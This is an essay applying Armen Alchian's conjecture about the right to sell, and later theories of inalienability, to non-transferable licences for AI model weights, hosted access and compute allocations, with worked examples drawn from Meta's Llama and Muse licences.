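# Alchian's alienability criterion and the resale of AI model weights and compute

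## Weights, compute and licences: what could be resold

A non-transferable licence is a permission that its holder may not pass to someone else. Such licences are common in software, and AI companies now use them for model weights, the file of learned numbers produced by training a large AI model. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can give customers the weights or let them use the model on the developer's own machines, and a cloud company can rent them chips to run a model of their choosing. These arrangements all come with terms, which often limit what customers can transfer to others.

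A licence that forbids transfer might keep a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), or the capacity to run one, from reaching people its issuer did not choose. One reason to think so comes from the economist Armen Alchian, who conjectured in 1965 that public and private ownership differ in their effects because a public owner cannot sell his share. No established doctrine applies that conjecture to AI licences, so the extension has to be judged on its own merits. Whether a ban on sale would work depends largely on exactly what the licence covers.

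### Three things a holder might pass on

A single model can reach the public in several forms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) listed four places to download the model's weights and seven platforms where customers could use it over the internet without downloading anything. A customer could also rent chips from a cloud company and load the weights onto them. The customer therefore ends up with a file, an account or a block of machine time, and transferring each of these to someone else works very differently.

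Take the file first. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (the learned numbers), and Meta ran it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter the file comes to about 816 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive and crosses a one-gigabit internet connection in a little under two hours. Whoever downloads it holds it physically, on a disk Meta does not control. Copying it takes nothing away from the person who had it before. Economists call a good rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others, and a weights file is about as non-rival as a good can be. (The profits are another matter. A second company selling the same model can certainly eat into the first one's revenue, but the first one's file still works as well as it did.)

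A developer that wants to withdraw weights it has released mostly has to rely on the licensee to delete them. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which covers part of an older model family, a licensee whose agreement Meta terminates must delete the materials and stop using them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, observe that developers who release weights, unlike companies that keep their models closed, often lack practical means to monitor, detect or remedy what happens downstream.

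Hosted access means using a model through an account or key while its weights stay on the provider's computers. On Vercel's gateway for software developers, for example, the developer creates a key, stores it in a settings file and sends it with each request. The gateway authenticates the request and routes it to an available provider. Hosted access is partly rival, since each request occupies some chips for some seconds, and a customer with a fixed quota who lets a friend use the key has less quota left. The provider can cancel the key so that the next request fails, but it cannot recall text or code that the model has already produced.

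A compute allocation is a right to a stated amount of time or capacity on AI chips, such as sixty-four chips for March. The cloud company keeps the hardware and gives the customer a login. Compute is plainly rival, because an hour that one customer uses on a chip is unavailable to anyone else. Unused hours can't be stored for later. The cloud company can shut off the login, but it can't undo finished computations, and a customer who used March to train a model may well have moved the weights elsewhere by then. A company that buys chips outright holds the hardware itself, so the seller has no login to shut off.

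| | Who holds it physically | Does one person's use leave less for another? | Can the issuer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | The licensee, and anyone with a copy | No | Only if every holder deletes it |
| Hosted access | The provider; the customer has a key | Partly: requests use up quota and chip time | Yes for future use, no for past outputs |
| Compute allocation | The cloud company; the customer has a login | Yes | Yes for unused time, no for finished work |

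Using a particular model takes both a copy of its weights and chips to run them on, and hosted access bundles the two. If a provider refuses someone an account, that person may still find the weights and rent chips. Someone who has the weights but no compute allocation may find a hosting company that already runs the model. These options depend on the model. Muse Spark Open needs only a pair of desktop machines, at least for one user, so limits on rented compute would not stop an individual from running it. Serving it to many thousands of customers at once still takes a data centre. If the developer has never released a model's weights, an outsider can only use hosted access or steal the weights.

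### Four acts that "transfer" can mean

Licence drafters, and especially readers, use "transfer" loosely. A small software firm that has downloaded Llama 3.2, for example, can pass on the weights even though its licence is "non-transferable". Meta grants each Llama 3.2 licensee a "non-exclusive, worldwide, non-transferable and royalty-free limited license", and the same sentence allows the licensee to distribute the materials. The grant in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same "non-transferable" wording.

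If the firm sells its business, it may want to assign the licence, which means handing its whole position under the agreement to the buyer. This is what "non-transferable" most directly rules out. For most buyers the ban makes no difference, because Meta offers the same terms for free to anyone who clicks "I Accept" or starts using the files. It could matter for a buyer who cannot get the standard terms. A company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the Llama 3.2 release has to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. If licences were freely assignable, such a company might try to take over the small firm's licence instead.

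The firm might instead keep its licence and grant a customer a sublicence under it. Meta's licence grants the rights to use, reproduce, distribute, copy and modify the materials and to create derivative works from them, but it does not list a right to sublicense. The customer gets permission directly from Meta, because anyone who uses or distributes any part of the materials agrees to be bound by the licence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* is more explicit, requiring anyone who passes on the model to specify that the recipient's rights are "directly granted by Company". The difference matters if the middleman's licence ends. A sublicensee's permission may end with it, but a direct licensee has an agreement with the developer and, on the natural reading, keeps it whatever happens to the person who supplied the copy.

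The Llama terms allow the firm to redistribute the weights, meaning to pass copies to others, provided that it includes a copy of the agreement, keeps an attribution notice with the files and displays the words "Built with Llama". The firm may also modify the weights and distribute the result, but if the result is another AI model, its name must begin with "Llama". The agreement doesn't cap the number of copies or forbid charging for them, so the firm could sell the weights in the everyday sense, even though it may not transfer its own licence.

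Redistribution of this kind is routine. Unsloth, an organisation separate from Meta, has converted Meta's newer model for use with other software and offers copies on its *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* page. The page carries the same licence label as the original, and a user can download and start the model with a single command.

The last act is the easiest to overlook because the firm transfers neither its licence nor its copy of the weights. It lets strangers send requests to the model through a website. A clause that forbade only assignment, sublicensing and redistribution would still allow this, and for many purposes the strangers would have what they wanted. Llama 3.2 licensees may offer such services under much the same labelling conditions as apply to copies. Meta also distinguishes between holding a model and using a service built on it. According to its Llama FAQ, people domiciled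 in the European Union may not use the multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) for their own purposes, but they may use products that others have built on them.

Meta's more recent terms instead restrict this fourth act, selling the model as a hosted service. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers can adapt the model or include it in their own software for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. The threshold covers commercially significant hosting companies but not hobbyists.

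In the Llama licence, "non-transferable" applies to the licensee's position under the contract, not to the model file. An issuer who wants to keep the weights on one customer's machines has to forbid redistribution explicitly, and one who also wants to control who uses the model has to restrict serving too. Whether a court would enforce such clauses, and against whom, is a separate question. Many developers impose neither restriction. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0, while 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, including Llama's. Apache 2.0 expressly allows users to distribute and sublicense the model, and the grant is irrevocable as long as they keep to the conditions. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for a smaller model in August,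 as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) records. Meta therefore has a permissive licence, a custom licence with a revenue threshold and an older "non-transferable" licence in circulation at the same time. Its hosted models are covered by the terms of the service rather than by an open-weight licence, as Baseten points out.

### Why issuers restrict transfer

Misuse is the reason for restricting resale that gets the most attention in discussions of AI safety. Screening customers does little good if a customer can pass the model to someone who would have failed the screening. Riley notes that the Muse Spark Open terms prohibit military and critical-infrastructure uses, and that Meta gave the model extra safety training because it would have to hold up without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Meta has so far kept the weights of its more advanced Muse Wonder private.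 *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons.

Export restrictions differ because the issuer is carrying out the government's choice rather than its own. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations, and a buyer in a permitted country defeats the restriction by shipping the chips on to a restricted one. Issuers therefore write the government's rules into their own terms. Meta requires Llama licensees to obey trade-compliance laws, and every recipient of a copy takes on the same agreement, so the duty passes to them too, at least formally.

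The commercial reasons are less discussed but probably explain more of the actual wording. A developer that gives its weights away does not want a rival to build a competing service from them, and both the 700-million-user clause and the $20 million clause look like attempts to prevent that. Another reason is price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for the same thing. It works only if the customers who pay less cannot easily resell what they buy. If a provider charges universities $2 for an amount of use that costs banks $10, a university could sell its share to a bank for $6. Both would be better off, but the provider would lose its $10 sale to the bank. If the university had bought extra use to resell, the provider would have received $2 for it and would be $8 short. If the university resold use it had already paid for and did not need, the provider would be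 short the full $10.

These motives require very different levels of success in restricting resale. A provider that wants to protect its prices can tolerate a fair amount of leakage, because it loses one sale per resale and the scheme as a whole remains profitable. A developer that wants to keep rivals from hosting its model can usually spot a breach, because a hosting business must advertise to find customers. Misuse is harder to prevent, because a person who should not have the model has every reason to keep quiet about it, and one unauthorised copy of a weights file can be enough to defeat the restriction, since its holder can make unlimited copies.

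## What Alchian said about the right to sell

The conjecture about public owners comes from Alchian's *Some Economics of Property Rights* (1965), a fourteen-page article in the Italian journal *Il Politico*. Alchian wanted to explain why public and private organisations behave differently even when they have the same goals. He had been working on the problem for some years. Econlib's *Wisdom from Armen Alchian* (2018) traces one passage to a report he wrote in 1961 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The article mentions licences twice, both times as an item in a list. Most of it is about theatres, bus lines and refuse collection, and what happens when nobody can sell a share in them.

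### Property as protected choice

Alchian defines a system of property rights as a method of giving particular people the authority to choose how to use particular goods, from among the uses that are not prohibited. Someone who holds a property right has some protection against other people making that choice against his will. The protection need not come from the state, and Alchian calls it a "gross error" to read him as if police power alone upheld property. Much of the protection comes from etiquette, custom and ostracism. For example, no law makes people print from left to right or keep up their gardens, but their neighbours will complain if they don't.

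Property rights protect the physical thing but not its price. Someone who owns iron can make window frames or fence posts from it, but he violates his neighbour's property if he shoves a piece through the neighbour's window. He violates nothing if he turns the iron into a product that draws away the neighbour's customers, even though the neighbour may lose far more than a window costs. A company that hosts a developer's open weights and wins the developer's customers does this commercial kind of harm. For protection from it, the developer has to rely on a licence term or a special right such as copyright.

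Later economists distinguished economic rights from legal rights, a distinction that Alchian's definition leaves implicit. *Economic Property Rights*, a book chapter that credits him with the idea, defines an economic right as a person's ability, "in expected terms", to make a choice about a thing, and a legal right as the authority under the law to make it. Because the economic right depends on probability, it is weaker for goods that are easy to steal. A thief who can use what he stole has an economic right to it but no legal right. By contrast, a person who wants to walk through Central Park at eleven at night has the legal right to do so, but a robber may take away the economic right.

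Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, objects that this is not a right. In his view, control of a thing is possession, and property exists only where a legal authority recognises the claim. Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, replied that both notions are useful for analysing behaviour and that neither is a moral judgment. Hodgson is probably right about the word, but the distinction still matters for a ban on resale. A licence clause can remove the legal right to sell immediately, while the economic right shrinks only to the extent that the holder finds it harder to sell and deliver the goods.

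Several people can hold different rights over one thing. In Alchian's example, A may grow wheat on a piece of land, B may walk across it, C may dump ashes and smoke on it, D may fly over it, and E may shake it with machinery next door. Each right may be transferable on its own. Under a lease, for example, the tenant decides where the furniture goes, while the landlord bears any rise or fall in the building's value. The Llama licence similarly separates distributing copies from assigning the contract.

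Following the economist Ronald Coase, Alchian says the original division of rights may not matter much. If a railway has the right to throw sparks onto a wheat field, the farmer can pay it to stop, and if the farmer has the right to forbid sparks, the railway can pay for permission. If bargaining and policing cost nothing, the land ends up in the same use either way, although one party ends up richer. This result depends on the parties being free to trade the right. Where bargaining is expensive, Alchian expects rights to collect into more convenient bundles, but he admits that he cannot be more precise.

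### The theatre and the auditorium

Alchian imagines a small town with two halls to find out what difference public ownership makes. A thousand shareholders each own one share of the theatre, and the town's thousand residents own the auditorium. Both halls can put on the same events, both try to make money, and the managers and staff of both took their jobs for the pay. These assumptions rule out the explanations most people would give, such as the number of owners, the profit motive or the kind of person who works for the government. A shareholder can still sell his share of the theatre, but a resident cannot sell his part of the auditorium.

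Alchian conjectures that the differences between public and private ownership arise from public owners' inability to sell their shares. He adds in parentheses that a person can also acquire a public share without buying it. He says this difference has a "unique importance", but does not claim that it is the only one or that nobody had noticed it before.

Alchian's parenthesis is about newcomers. When someone moves to the town, the auditorium has 1,001 owners, and each of the original thousand owns a slightly smaller part of the same building. When a company issues a new share, it normally receives something worth at least as much in return, so the old shareholders own a smaller fraction of a larger whole. Alchian is tempted to emphasise this difference but sets it aside. If the town admitted no newcomers, the auditorium would still be public property, and its owners still could not sell their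 shares. *On the Nature and Consequences of Private and Public Enterprises* (De Alessi, 1982) restates the conjecture purely in terms of how much it costs to transfer a share. Under open-weight licensing, newcomers also acquire a position without buying it from anybody, but they do not dilute anyone else's.

Alchian also puts the point "less euphemistically": public ownership is compulsory. Every member of the public bears it and no member can get rid of it, short of moving to another town. The theatre's shareholder can be out of the theatre business by the afternoon and still live across the street. Alchian remarks that calling something compulsory is usually a good start toward condemning it. De Alessi's version is milder and perhaps more accurate, since it makes the difference one of degree. A taxpayer can change what he owns by moving, or by getting the enterprise run differently, but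 both are expensive. (A homeowner who leaves a well-run town may also recover some of the value of its public services in the price of the house. Alchian does not discuss this, and it weakens the contrast somewhat.)

### A hundred people and ten enterprises

Alchian uses a numerical example to show why it matters whether an owner can sell. A community has 100 people and 10 enterprises. Anyone who spends a tenth of his working year acting as an owner of one enterprise produces a gain of $1,000 there. Each person therefore produces $10,000 over a full year, however he divides his time among them.

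Suppose first that each person owns a hundredth of all ten enterprises and divides the year equally among them. Of the $10,000 he produces in a year, he keeps $100, and the other $9,900 goes to his 99 neighbours. Together his neighbours produce $990,000, and his hundredth of that is $9,900. He ends the year with $10,000, of which $100 comes from his own work.

If each person exchanges these scattered holdings for a tenth of a single enterprise and works there all year, he still produces $10,000 but now keeps $1,000 of it, and he receives $9,000 from the work of his nine co-owners. In the extreme case, Alchian splits the ten enterprises into a hundred, each with one owner who keeps the whole $10,000 he produces. He likens the three arrangements to public ownership, a corporation and a sole proprietorship. The last row of the table extends his example to a person who chooses to work a tenth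 less.

| | A hundredth of all ten enterprises | A tenth of one enterprise | Sole owner of one small enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from own work | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Gain from others' work | $9,900 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Total | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Own loss from doing a tenth less work | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |

The totals are equal because Alchian assumed that everyone works equally hard in all three cases, but the last row gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Suppose each person would give up $50 for five extra weeks of leisure. If he owns a hundredth of everything, he takes the five weeks because they cost him only $10. If he owns a tenth of one enterprise, they would cost him $100, so he stays at work. If all 100 people take the time off, the community produces $100,000 less, and each person loses $1,000 in exchange for leisure worth $50 to him.

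The results in the table depend on how concentrated each person's holdings are, and selling matters only because it lets people concentrate them. Alchian concedes that many people might like the first arrangement because they hope to live off the others. He needs only one person who would rather depend on himself and who prefers at least some more wealth to some more leisure. That person values the shares more than some of their present holders do and will offer to buy them. Alchian concludes that if the town made its shares saleable, they would in effect become private property and ownership would move at least as far as the second column. Trading alone could not move it to the third, because there are only ten enterprises and a hundred people cannot each be the sole owner of one.

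The arithmetic is the same for both halls at first, because the theatre's thousand shareholders, with one share apiece, have holdings just as diluted as the residents' holdings in the auditorium. On the day the theatre opens, an owner of either building who reports a leak in the roof gets only a thousandth of the benefit. But only a theatre shareholder can buy more shares, and one who buys 300 more has enough at stake to look after the roof. If nobody ever does, this part of the argument predicts very little, and the conjecture has to rest on the other effects of a market in shares.

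### What a market in shares adds

People differ in their talents as owners, and Alchian thinks economists had overlooked this. Someone who knows woodworking can tell a good furniture company from a bad one. When he and others like him buy shares in a good one, the price rises, and the company can borrow or issue new shares more easily. They don't have to improve the company themselves. Boettke, in *Why Did Armen Alchian Have to Teach Economists About Property Rights?*, describes this as a division of ownership, alongside the more familiar division of labour. Public ownership nearly rules it out, because the woodworker holds the same stake in the town's waterworks and bus service as everyone else, whatever he knows about pipes or buses. The town can still hire specialists to run them.

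Owners also bear risk, and some people mind it less than others. Alchian gives the example of a top administrator at the Carnation Milk Company who prefers to hold shares in an electronics firm, so that he uses his skill in one company and takes his risks in another. Alchian also defends the many shareholders who never vote or think about management, though critics of the modern corporation deplored their passivity. These shareholders are relying on the active owners' judgment, and somebody has to bear the loss when a business does badly. The people who most want to bear a company's risk can buy it from the others, while the residents of a town all have to bear the risk of whoever is running it.

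Saleable shares also have a price, which reflects what buyers expect the theatre to earn in the future. Suppose a new manager runs the theatre so badly that its profits fall by $5,000 a year, or $5 a share, and nobody expects an improvement. Buyers who want a 5% return will pay about $100 less for each share, so the owners bear the whole loss at once instead of over decades. An outsider who thinks he could do better might buy 501 shares at the low price, replace the manager and make roughly $50,000 when the price recovers. The auditorium may have published accounts, a local newspaper and an election every few years, all of which can expose a bad manager, but none of them lets an outsider buy a stake and profit from correcting the failure.

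### Who bears the cost of a decision

Alchian derives what he calls a theorem from these effects, though he introduces it with the words "we conjecture". Under public ownership, the person who makes a decision bears less of its costs, and receives less of the gains from saving money, than under private ownership with a similar number of owners. Other people bear the rest of the costs, which are no smaller in total. If a city manager sets up a refuse service that loses a great deal of money, the city can dismiss him. A private owner who makes the same mistake loses his job and everything he invested in the business. The Fraser Institute's *Can Property Rights Help Us Understand People’s Actions and Even Reduce Conflict?* (2023) retells the example and adds that the manager's superiors are also officials, who do not lose their own money by keeping him on.

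Alchian expects public bodies to compensate by restricting what their agents can do. His examples are civil service rules, limits on nepotism, tenure, single salary scales for teachers, sealed bids and line-item budgets. A private firm has less need of such rules because its owners bear the losses from bad decisions. The rules are themselves costly, which is partly why he considers public agencies less efficient. In many cases no rule can make up the difference; nobody has found a way, for example, to charge a voter for a foolish vote. By the same reasoning, anyone who takes away a holder's right to sell should expect to need other controls.

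Alchian insists that the defects of public ownership are no more a reason to reject it than the defects of the human eye are a reason to reject eyes. He also argues that the market's defects don't automatically justify government taking over an activity. People sometimes choose public ownership because they don't want the effects of private ownership. A city that sold its parks and golf courses could no longer use them to subsidize particular groups, and few people would want the army sold.

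The early evidence mostly supported Alchian. De Alessi reviewed studies of American electric utilities and reported that municipal companies kept their managers longer, changed their prices less often and adopted cost-saving innovations more slowly than regulated private ones. They also charged less, though this seems to have been largely because of taxes. Public hospitals had more explicit and more binding internal monitoring rules than other hospitals, as Alchian's prediction about extra constraints would suggest. De Alessi describes private firms as typically more efficient by market standards, but he doesn't think this shows which form of ownership is more desirable.

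Most of these comparisons came from industries with heavy regulation and little competition. To avoid that problem, Caves and Christensen (1980), in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment*, compared Canada's two large railways, one of which the government owned. They found no sign that the government's railway was less productive, and concluded that competition had overcome any tendency toward inefficiency. So a firm whose owners cannot sell their stakes need not be badly run, at least where customers can go elsewhere.

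This evidence is also hard to use in support of the conjecture because a municipal utility differs from a private one in its taxes, subsidies and dependence on voters, as well as in whether anyone can sell a share of it. Organisations outside government that have no saleable shares would make a better test. De Alessi mentions mutual savings banks, churches and country clubs, and suggests that people choose these forms when they want less response to market incentives. The Fraser Institute chapter recounts another example, from Alchian and William Allen's textbook. Every year more people wanted tickets to the Rose Bowl, an American college football game, than could get them at the official price. The association that sold them had no private owners, and no individual could claim a share of the proceeds. Its officials therefore had little to gain from a higher price and much to gain from cheap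 tickets for their friends, who invited them to the best clubs. Although this is only one case, it suggests that the lack of an owner mattered more than the presence of a government.

### Selling as one part of private property

Alchian's later encyclopedia entry on property rights, now on the economics website Econlib, divides private property into three rights: the exclusive right to choose how to use a resource, the exclusive right to its services, and the right to exchange it on terms that both sides accept. The owner of a flat decides whether to live in it or let it, keeps the rent if he lets it, and may sell it, lease it or give it away. If the law forbids the sale, the flat is still his private property, but his rights over it are reduced. Alchian is more openly partisan here than in 1965, and says he considers most such restrictions harmful.

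Alchian criticizes weaker rights to sell partly because, he argues, they give personal characteristics more influence over who gets what. When a landlord can charge what he likes, an applicant he is prejudiced against can offer a higher rent, and he loses the extra money if he turns her down. Under rent control she cannot outbid anyone, so the landlord's opinion of her race or religion counts for more. An AI developer that screens customers for fear of misuse seeks the same effect deliberately, because it wants the customer's identity to count for more than the size of the offer.

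The entry also describes a partial restriction on the right to sell. In partnerships and joint ventures, where each member's wealth depends heavily on how the others behave, a member can usually sell his share only to a buyer the others approve. Alchian reports this as ordinary practice and does not criticise it.

The labels "public" and "private" become less helpful when different parties can hold different ownership rights in the same resource. In a 1973 article on property rights, Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that the state may hold some of the rights to a resource while private people hold others, so it is somewhat arbitrary to say when the whole resource has changed from one kind of property to the other. For example, a town might own an auditorium, lease its café to a private operator for twenty years and forbid him to transfer the lease. The operator chooses the menu and keeps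 the profits. Alchian's conjecture predicts the effect of the ban on transfer, whether the café is called public or private. A business with a non-transferable licence is in a similar position, except that it can usually give up the licence whenever it likes, which a resident of the town cannot do with the auditorium.

### Behaviour under a given rule

In all of these examples, the behaviour follows from the rule. The Fraser Institute chapter describes another case from the 1973 article, in which Canada let hunters take a total of 50,000 seals, first come, first served. Alchian and Demsetz attributed the brutality of the hunt to the hunters' rush to take seals before the total was reached. Their explanation depends on the limit being enforced, but they were asking how hunters behave under a limit, which is a separate question from how a government enforces one.

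The 1965 conjecture has the same form. Alchian starts from residents who cannot sell their shares and works out how they and their officials will behave. He does not explain what stops them from selling, though an auditorium requires little explanation. The town gives votes and services to people because they live there, so the ban needs little enforcement, since a stranger who paid a resident for his share would receive nothing.

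Elsewhere, whether people obey a ban on resale depends on the cost of watching them and on their reasons for obeying. In his entry for Econlib, Alchian notes that owners can police the use of furniture or shoes much more cheaply than the use of air or underground water, and that ideas and melodies cost almost nothing to copy. Hodgson adds a motive that Alchian's framework tends to leave out. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's survey of several hundred people in Chicago as evidence that many obey the law partly because they think it right, not only because they fear the penalty. A forecast of whether a licensee will respect a ban on resale has to start from such costs and motives, since Alchian's conjecture is about what happens when people obey the ban.

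## Where a non-transferable licence fits among limits on sale

A company with a non-transferable licence is in most respects closer to a tenant than to a resident who co-owns Alchian's auditorium. Neither the company nor the resident can sell what they hold, but that similarity alone is not enough for Alchian's predictions about public owners to apply to licensees.

### The licence and the auditorium share

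| | Resident's share of the auditorium | Non-transferable licence to run a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the holder sell it? | No | No |
| Can the holder give it up? | Only by leaving town | Usually, by deleting the files, though a paying customer may still owe fees |
| Does the holder get it without buying it? | Yes, by moving in | Yes if the licence is free, no if it is commercial |
| Who bears a change in its value? | All the residents, whether they like it or not | The developer and the licensee, in different ways |
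| Who can revoke it? | Nobody, while the resident stays | The developer, on whatever grounds the licence allows |

Suppose a company agrees to pay $100,000 a year for three years to run a model on its own machines. After a year, the developer raises the price for new customers to $150,000. The company now saves $50,000 in each remaining year, but only if it still wants the model, because it can't sell its cheap licence to anyone else. If a better model comes out for free instead, the company still owes $200,000 and the developer loses its future customers. The licensee therefore bears some of the risk, but unlike the resident it chose to do so, and it knows when the risk will end.

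Alchian did not discuss revocation, which hardly arises with a town's auditorium. The town can vote to sell the building, but it does not usually cancel one resident's share and leave the neighbours with theirs. A developer can end a single customer's licence, though the customer's risk depends on the terms. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions, while a commercial licence may let the developer stop renewing for any reason.

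The table leaves out the developer, which owns the model. The developer can sell its rights in the model, and its shareholders can sell their shares. An outsider who thinks the developer is wasting a good model can buy the company and replace its managers. The licensees' inability to sell is therefore no reason to expect the developer to manage the model badly. At most, it affects how carefully each licensee uses its own licence.

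Alchian listed licences, along with corporations, trusts and marriages, as voluntary ways to share rights. The reasoning in Econlib's *Property Rights* implies that a non-transferable licence is a private right that its holder cannot transfer, while the owner who grants it may still sell what they own.

### Who forbids the sale, and for whose benefit

Lawyers have finer categories than public and private. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, classified rights by what an outsider has to do to obtain them. Under a property rule, he must buy the right at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, he can take it without the holder's consent if he pays a price set by a court or another public body. If the right is inalienable, he cannot buy it even from a holder who wants to sell. The same house can come under all three rules, since a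 neighbour has to buy it, the government can take it and pay compensation, and nobody can validly buy it from an owner who is drunk.

A developer can waive a non-transfer clause, so the clause does not make the licence inalienable. A licensee who has found a buyer can ask the developer for permission, and the developer can charge for it. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protects the developer's right to block the transfer. By contrast, if export controls forbid a sale of chips to a particular buyer, the manufacturer and the customer cannot make it lawful by agreeing on a price.

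One speaker in *Time, Property Rights, and the Common Law*, a law-review discussion, also distinguishes limits that people accept by contract from limits that a government imposes, because only contractual limits come from a process in which both sides expect to gain. This is a fair reason to worry less about a licence clause than about a statute, but it applies only to the people who signed. Someone who would have bought the licence second-hand never agreed to the clause, and neither did the people whom a reckless buyer might harm.

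Harm to third parties is one of Calabresi and Melamed's main reasons for forbidding a sale. Their example is a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours would lose more than the two parties gain, but there are too many of them to organise and pay the owner to refuse. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the harm. If the tax would be so high that nobody would pay it, calculating it is a waste of money, and the state might as well ban the sale.

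The argument also applies to selling a model to a buyer who would use it for large-scale fraud, since the victims are scattered and most do not yet know they will be defrauded. But Calabresi and Melamed's ban covers only sales to polluters, while the usual non-transfer clause also stops a licensee from selling to a hospital. Such a broad ban makes sense only if checking each buyer would cost more than the harmless sales are worth, or if the developer wants to do the checking itself.

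Calabresi and Melamed also warn that some group gains from a ban on sale, whatever the stated reason, and that this gain may be the real reason. A developer that forbids resale for fear of misuse also protects itself from competition by its own customers, and both motives can be sincere. One rough test is whether the developer approves transfers to buyers who would pass its own safety checks. If it refuses even those transfers, the clause probably serves mainly to protect its prices.

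### Limits on the holder, the use and the transfer

Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) separates limits on who may hold a right, on what the holder may or must do with it, and on how it may pass to someone else. Meta's licences contain all three. The 700-million-user clause in the Llama 3.2 licence limits who may hold the standard licence, the ban on military uses of Muse Spark Open limits what a holder may do, and the word "non-transferable" limits how the licence may pass to someone else.

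Limits on transferring a right can also treat gifts and sales differently. *Economic Property Rights* points out that parents can give a child up for adoption but cannot sell the child, while the assets of an insolvent estate can be sold but not given to a friend. The difference matters for AI models because some people who would pass on a restricted model don't want money for it. They may believe that everyone should have it, or want credit for releasing it. A clause that banned only sales would still let them give the model away, so a developer worried about misuse needs to ban gifts as well.

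Rose-Ackerman regards limits on transfer as a second-best tool, useful when a more direct remedy is unavailable or costs too much. A developer would rather forbid fraud than resale, but it can't see what customers do with weights on their own machines. It may hope that a transfer will be easier to notice.

*Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman, 2019) describes a middle rule under which a holder may transfer a right but keeps a power to revoke the transfer, and cannot sell that power. Under such a rule, a developer could freely sell accounts for hosted access but could not give up its power to shut them off. The rule would do much less for weights, since the developer could revoke the permission but could not take back the copies.

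### Screening out people who plan to resell

All of these limits seem to act when a holder tries to sell. Fennell (2009), in *Adjusting Alienability*, is more interested in the earlier decision to acquire. Someone who knows he can't resell a thing may decide not to acquire it, so a ban on transfer can change who holds the thing even if nobody ever attempts a forbidden sale. She has in mind people who acquire something only because somebody else will need it, such as ticket scalpers, or speculators who registered well-known companies' names as internet addresses and offered to sell them to the companies.

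Her most memorable example is a bad trombone player in a block of flats. The neighbours would pay the player to stop, which gives people with no interest in music a reason to take up the trombone. The neighbours can't easily tell a beginner from an extortionist by listening. If players can't sell their right to practise, extortionists have no reason to start, so whoever is still playing presumably wants to learn, and nobody has to ask about motives.

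An AI developer could use a non-transferable licence in the same way. In one hypothetical case, a licence costs $50,000. A hospital expects to get $80,000 of value from using the model. A reseller expects perhaps $5,000 of value from using it himself, but $200,000 from supplying companies that the developer has turned away. If the licence allows resale, both buy it. If it forbids resale, and the reseller thinks he has only a one-in-ten chance of completing the sales anyway, the licence is worth $25,000 to him, so only the hospital buys it. The developer has kept out the reseller without investigating either applicant.

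The screening in this example can easily fail. The reseller stays away only if he thinks his chance of success is below 22.5%, so a ban that nobody expects the developer to enforce has almost no effect on him. The price matters just as much. If the licence is free, the reseller applies even at a one-in-ten chance, because he expects to gain $25,000 and pays nothing. The developer would then need him to fear a penalty worth more than that, or would have to put some other burden on applying. This is a serious problem for open-weight licences, most of which cost nothing and take effect with a click, leaving Fennell's mechanism little means of deterring resellers.

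Even a well-enforced ban does not deter people who want the thing for themselves. Fennell gives the example of someone who builds an ugly fence to annoy his neighbour. A ban on selling the right to the fence deters a builder who hopes the neighbour will pay him to take it down, but not one who enjoys the neighbour's misery. Similarly, a criminal group that expects to make $300,000 from fraud with the model will pay $50,000 for it and has no wish to share it with competitors, so it looks like the sincere user the ban is supposed to select. This is probably the most important limit on screening for misuse, since the worst applicants may be the ones who most want to use the model.

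Screening also works only on people who intend to resell when they apply. It misses a start-up that buys a licence in good faith, runs short of money two years later and receives a tempting offer. It also misses an employee with his own plans, because he never applied. Fennell admits that her argument fails if the forbidden deals do not mainly attract insincere people. If most would-be sellers are universities that overestimated how much capacity they needed, a ban on resale will deter cautious universities and do little about traffickers.

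A ban on transfer can also protect a choice that somebody else has already made. Fennell mentions that because students cannot sell their places at a law school, the admissions office has to apply its criteria only once. *Economic Property Rights* cites work by Douglas Allen on the British navy that makes the reason clearer. Allen argued that the Crown stopped captains from selling their commissions because the highest bidders would have been men who wanted to capture merchant ships for the prize money and would never have attacked the enemy. A developer that vets its customers is likewise concerned with the buyer's purpose. The vetting catches some of the bad users whom Fennell's mechanism misses, and the ban, if people obey it, stops approved customers from undoing the vetting.

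### When a right is unsaleable in law and sold in fact

Whether people obey a limit on sale is a question about economic rights rather than legal ones. *Economic Property Rights*, by Yoram Barzel and Douglas Allen, treats inalienability as a limit on legal authority. Legal rights usually strengthen economic rights, but Barzel and Allen consider them neither necessary nor sufficient for economic rights. In their example, employees who print their Christmas letters on the office copier own a small part of it economically, though not legally, because the firm finds it too expensive to stop them.

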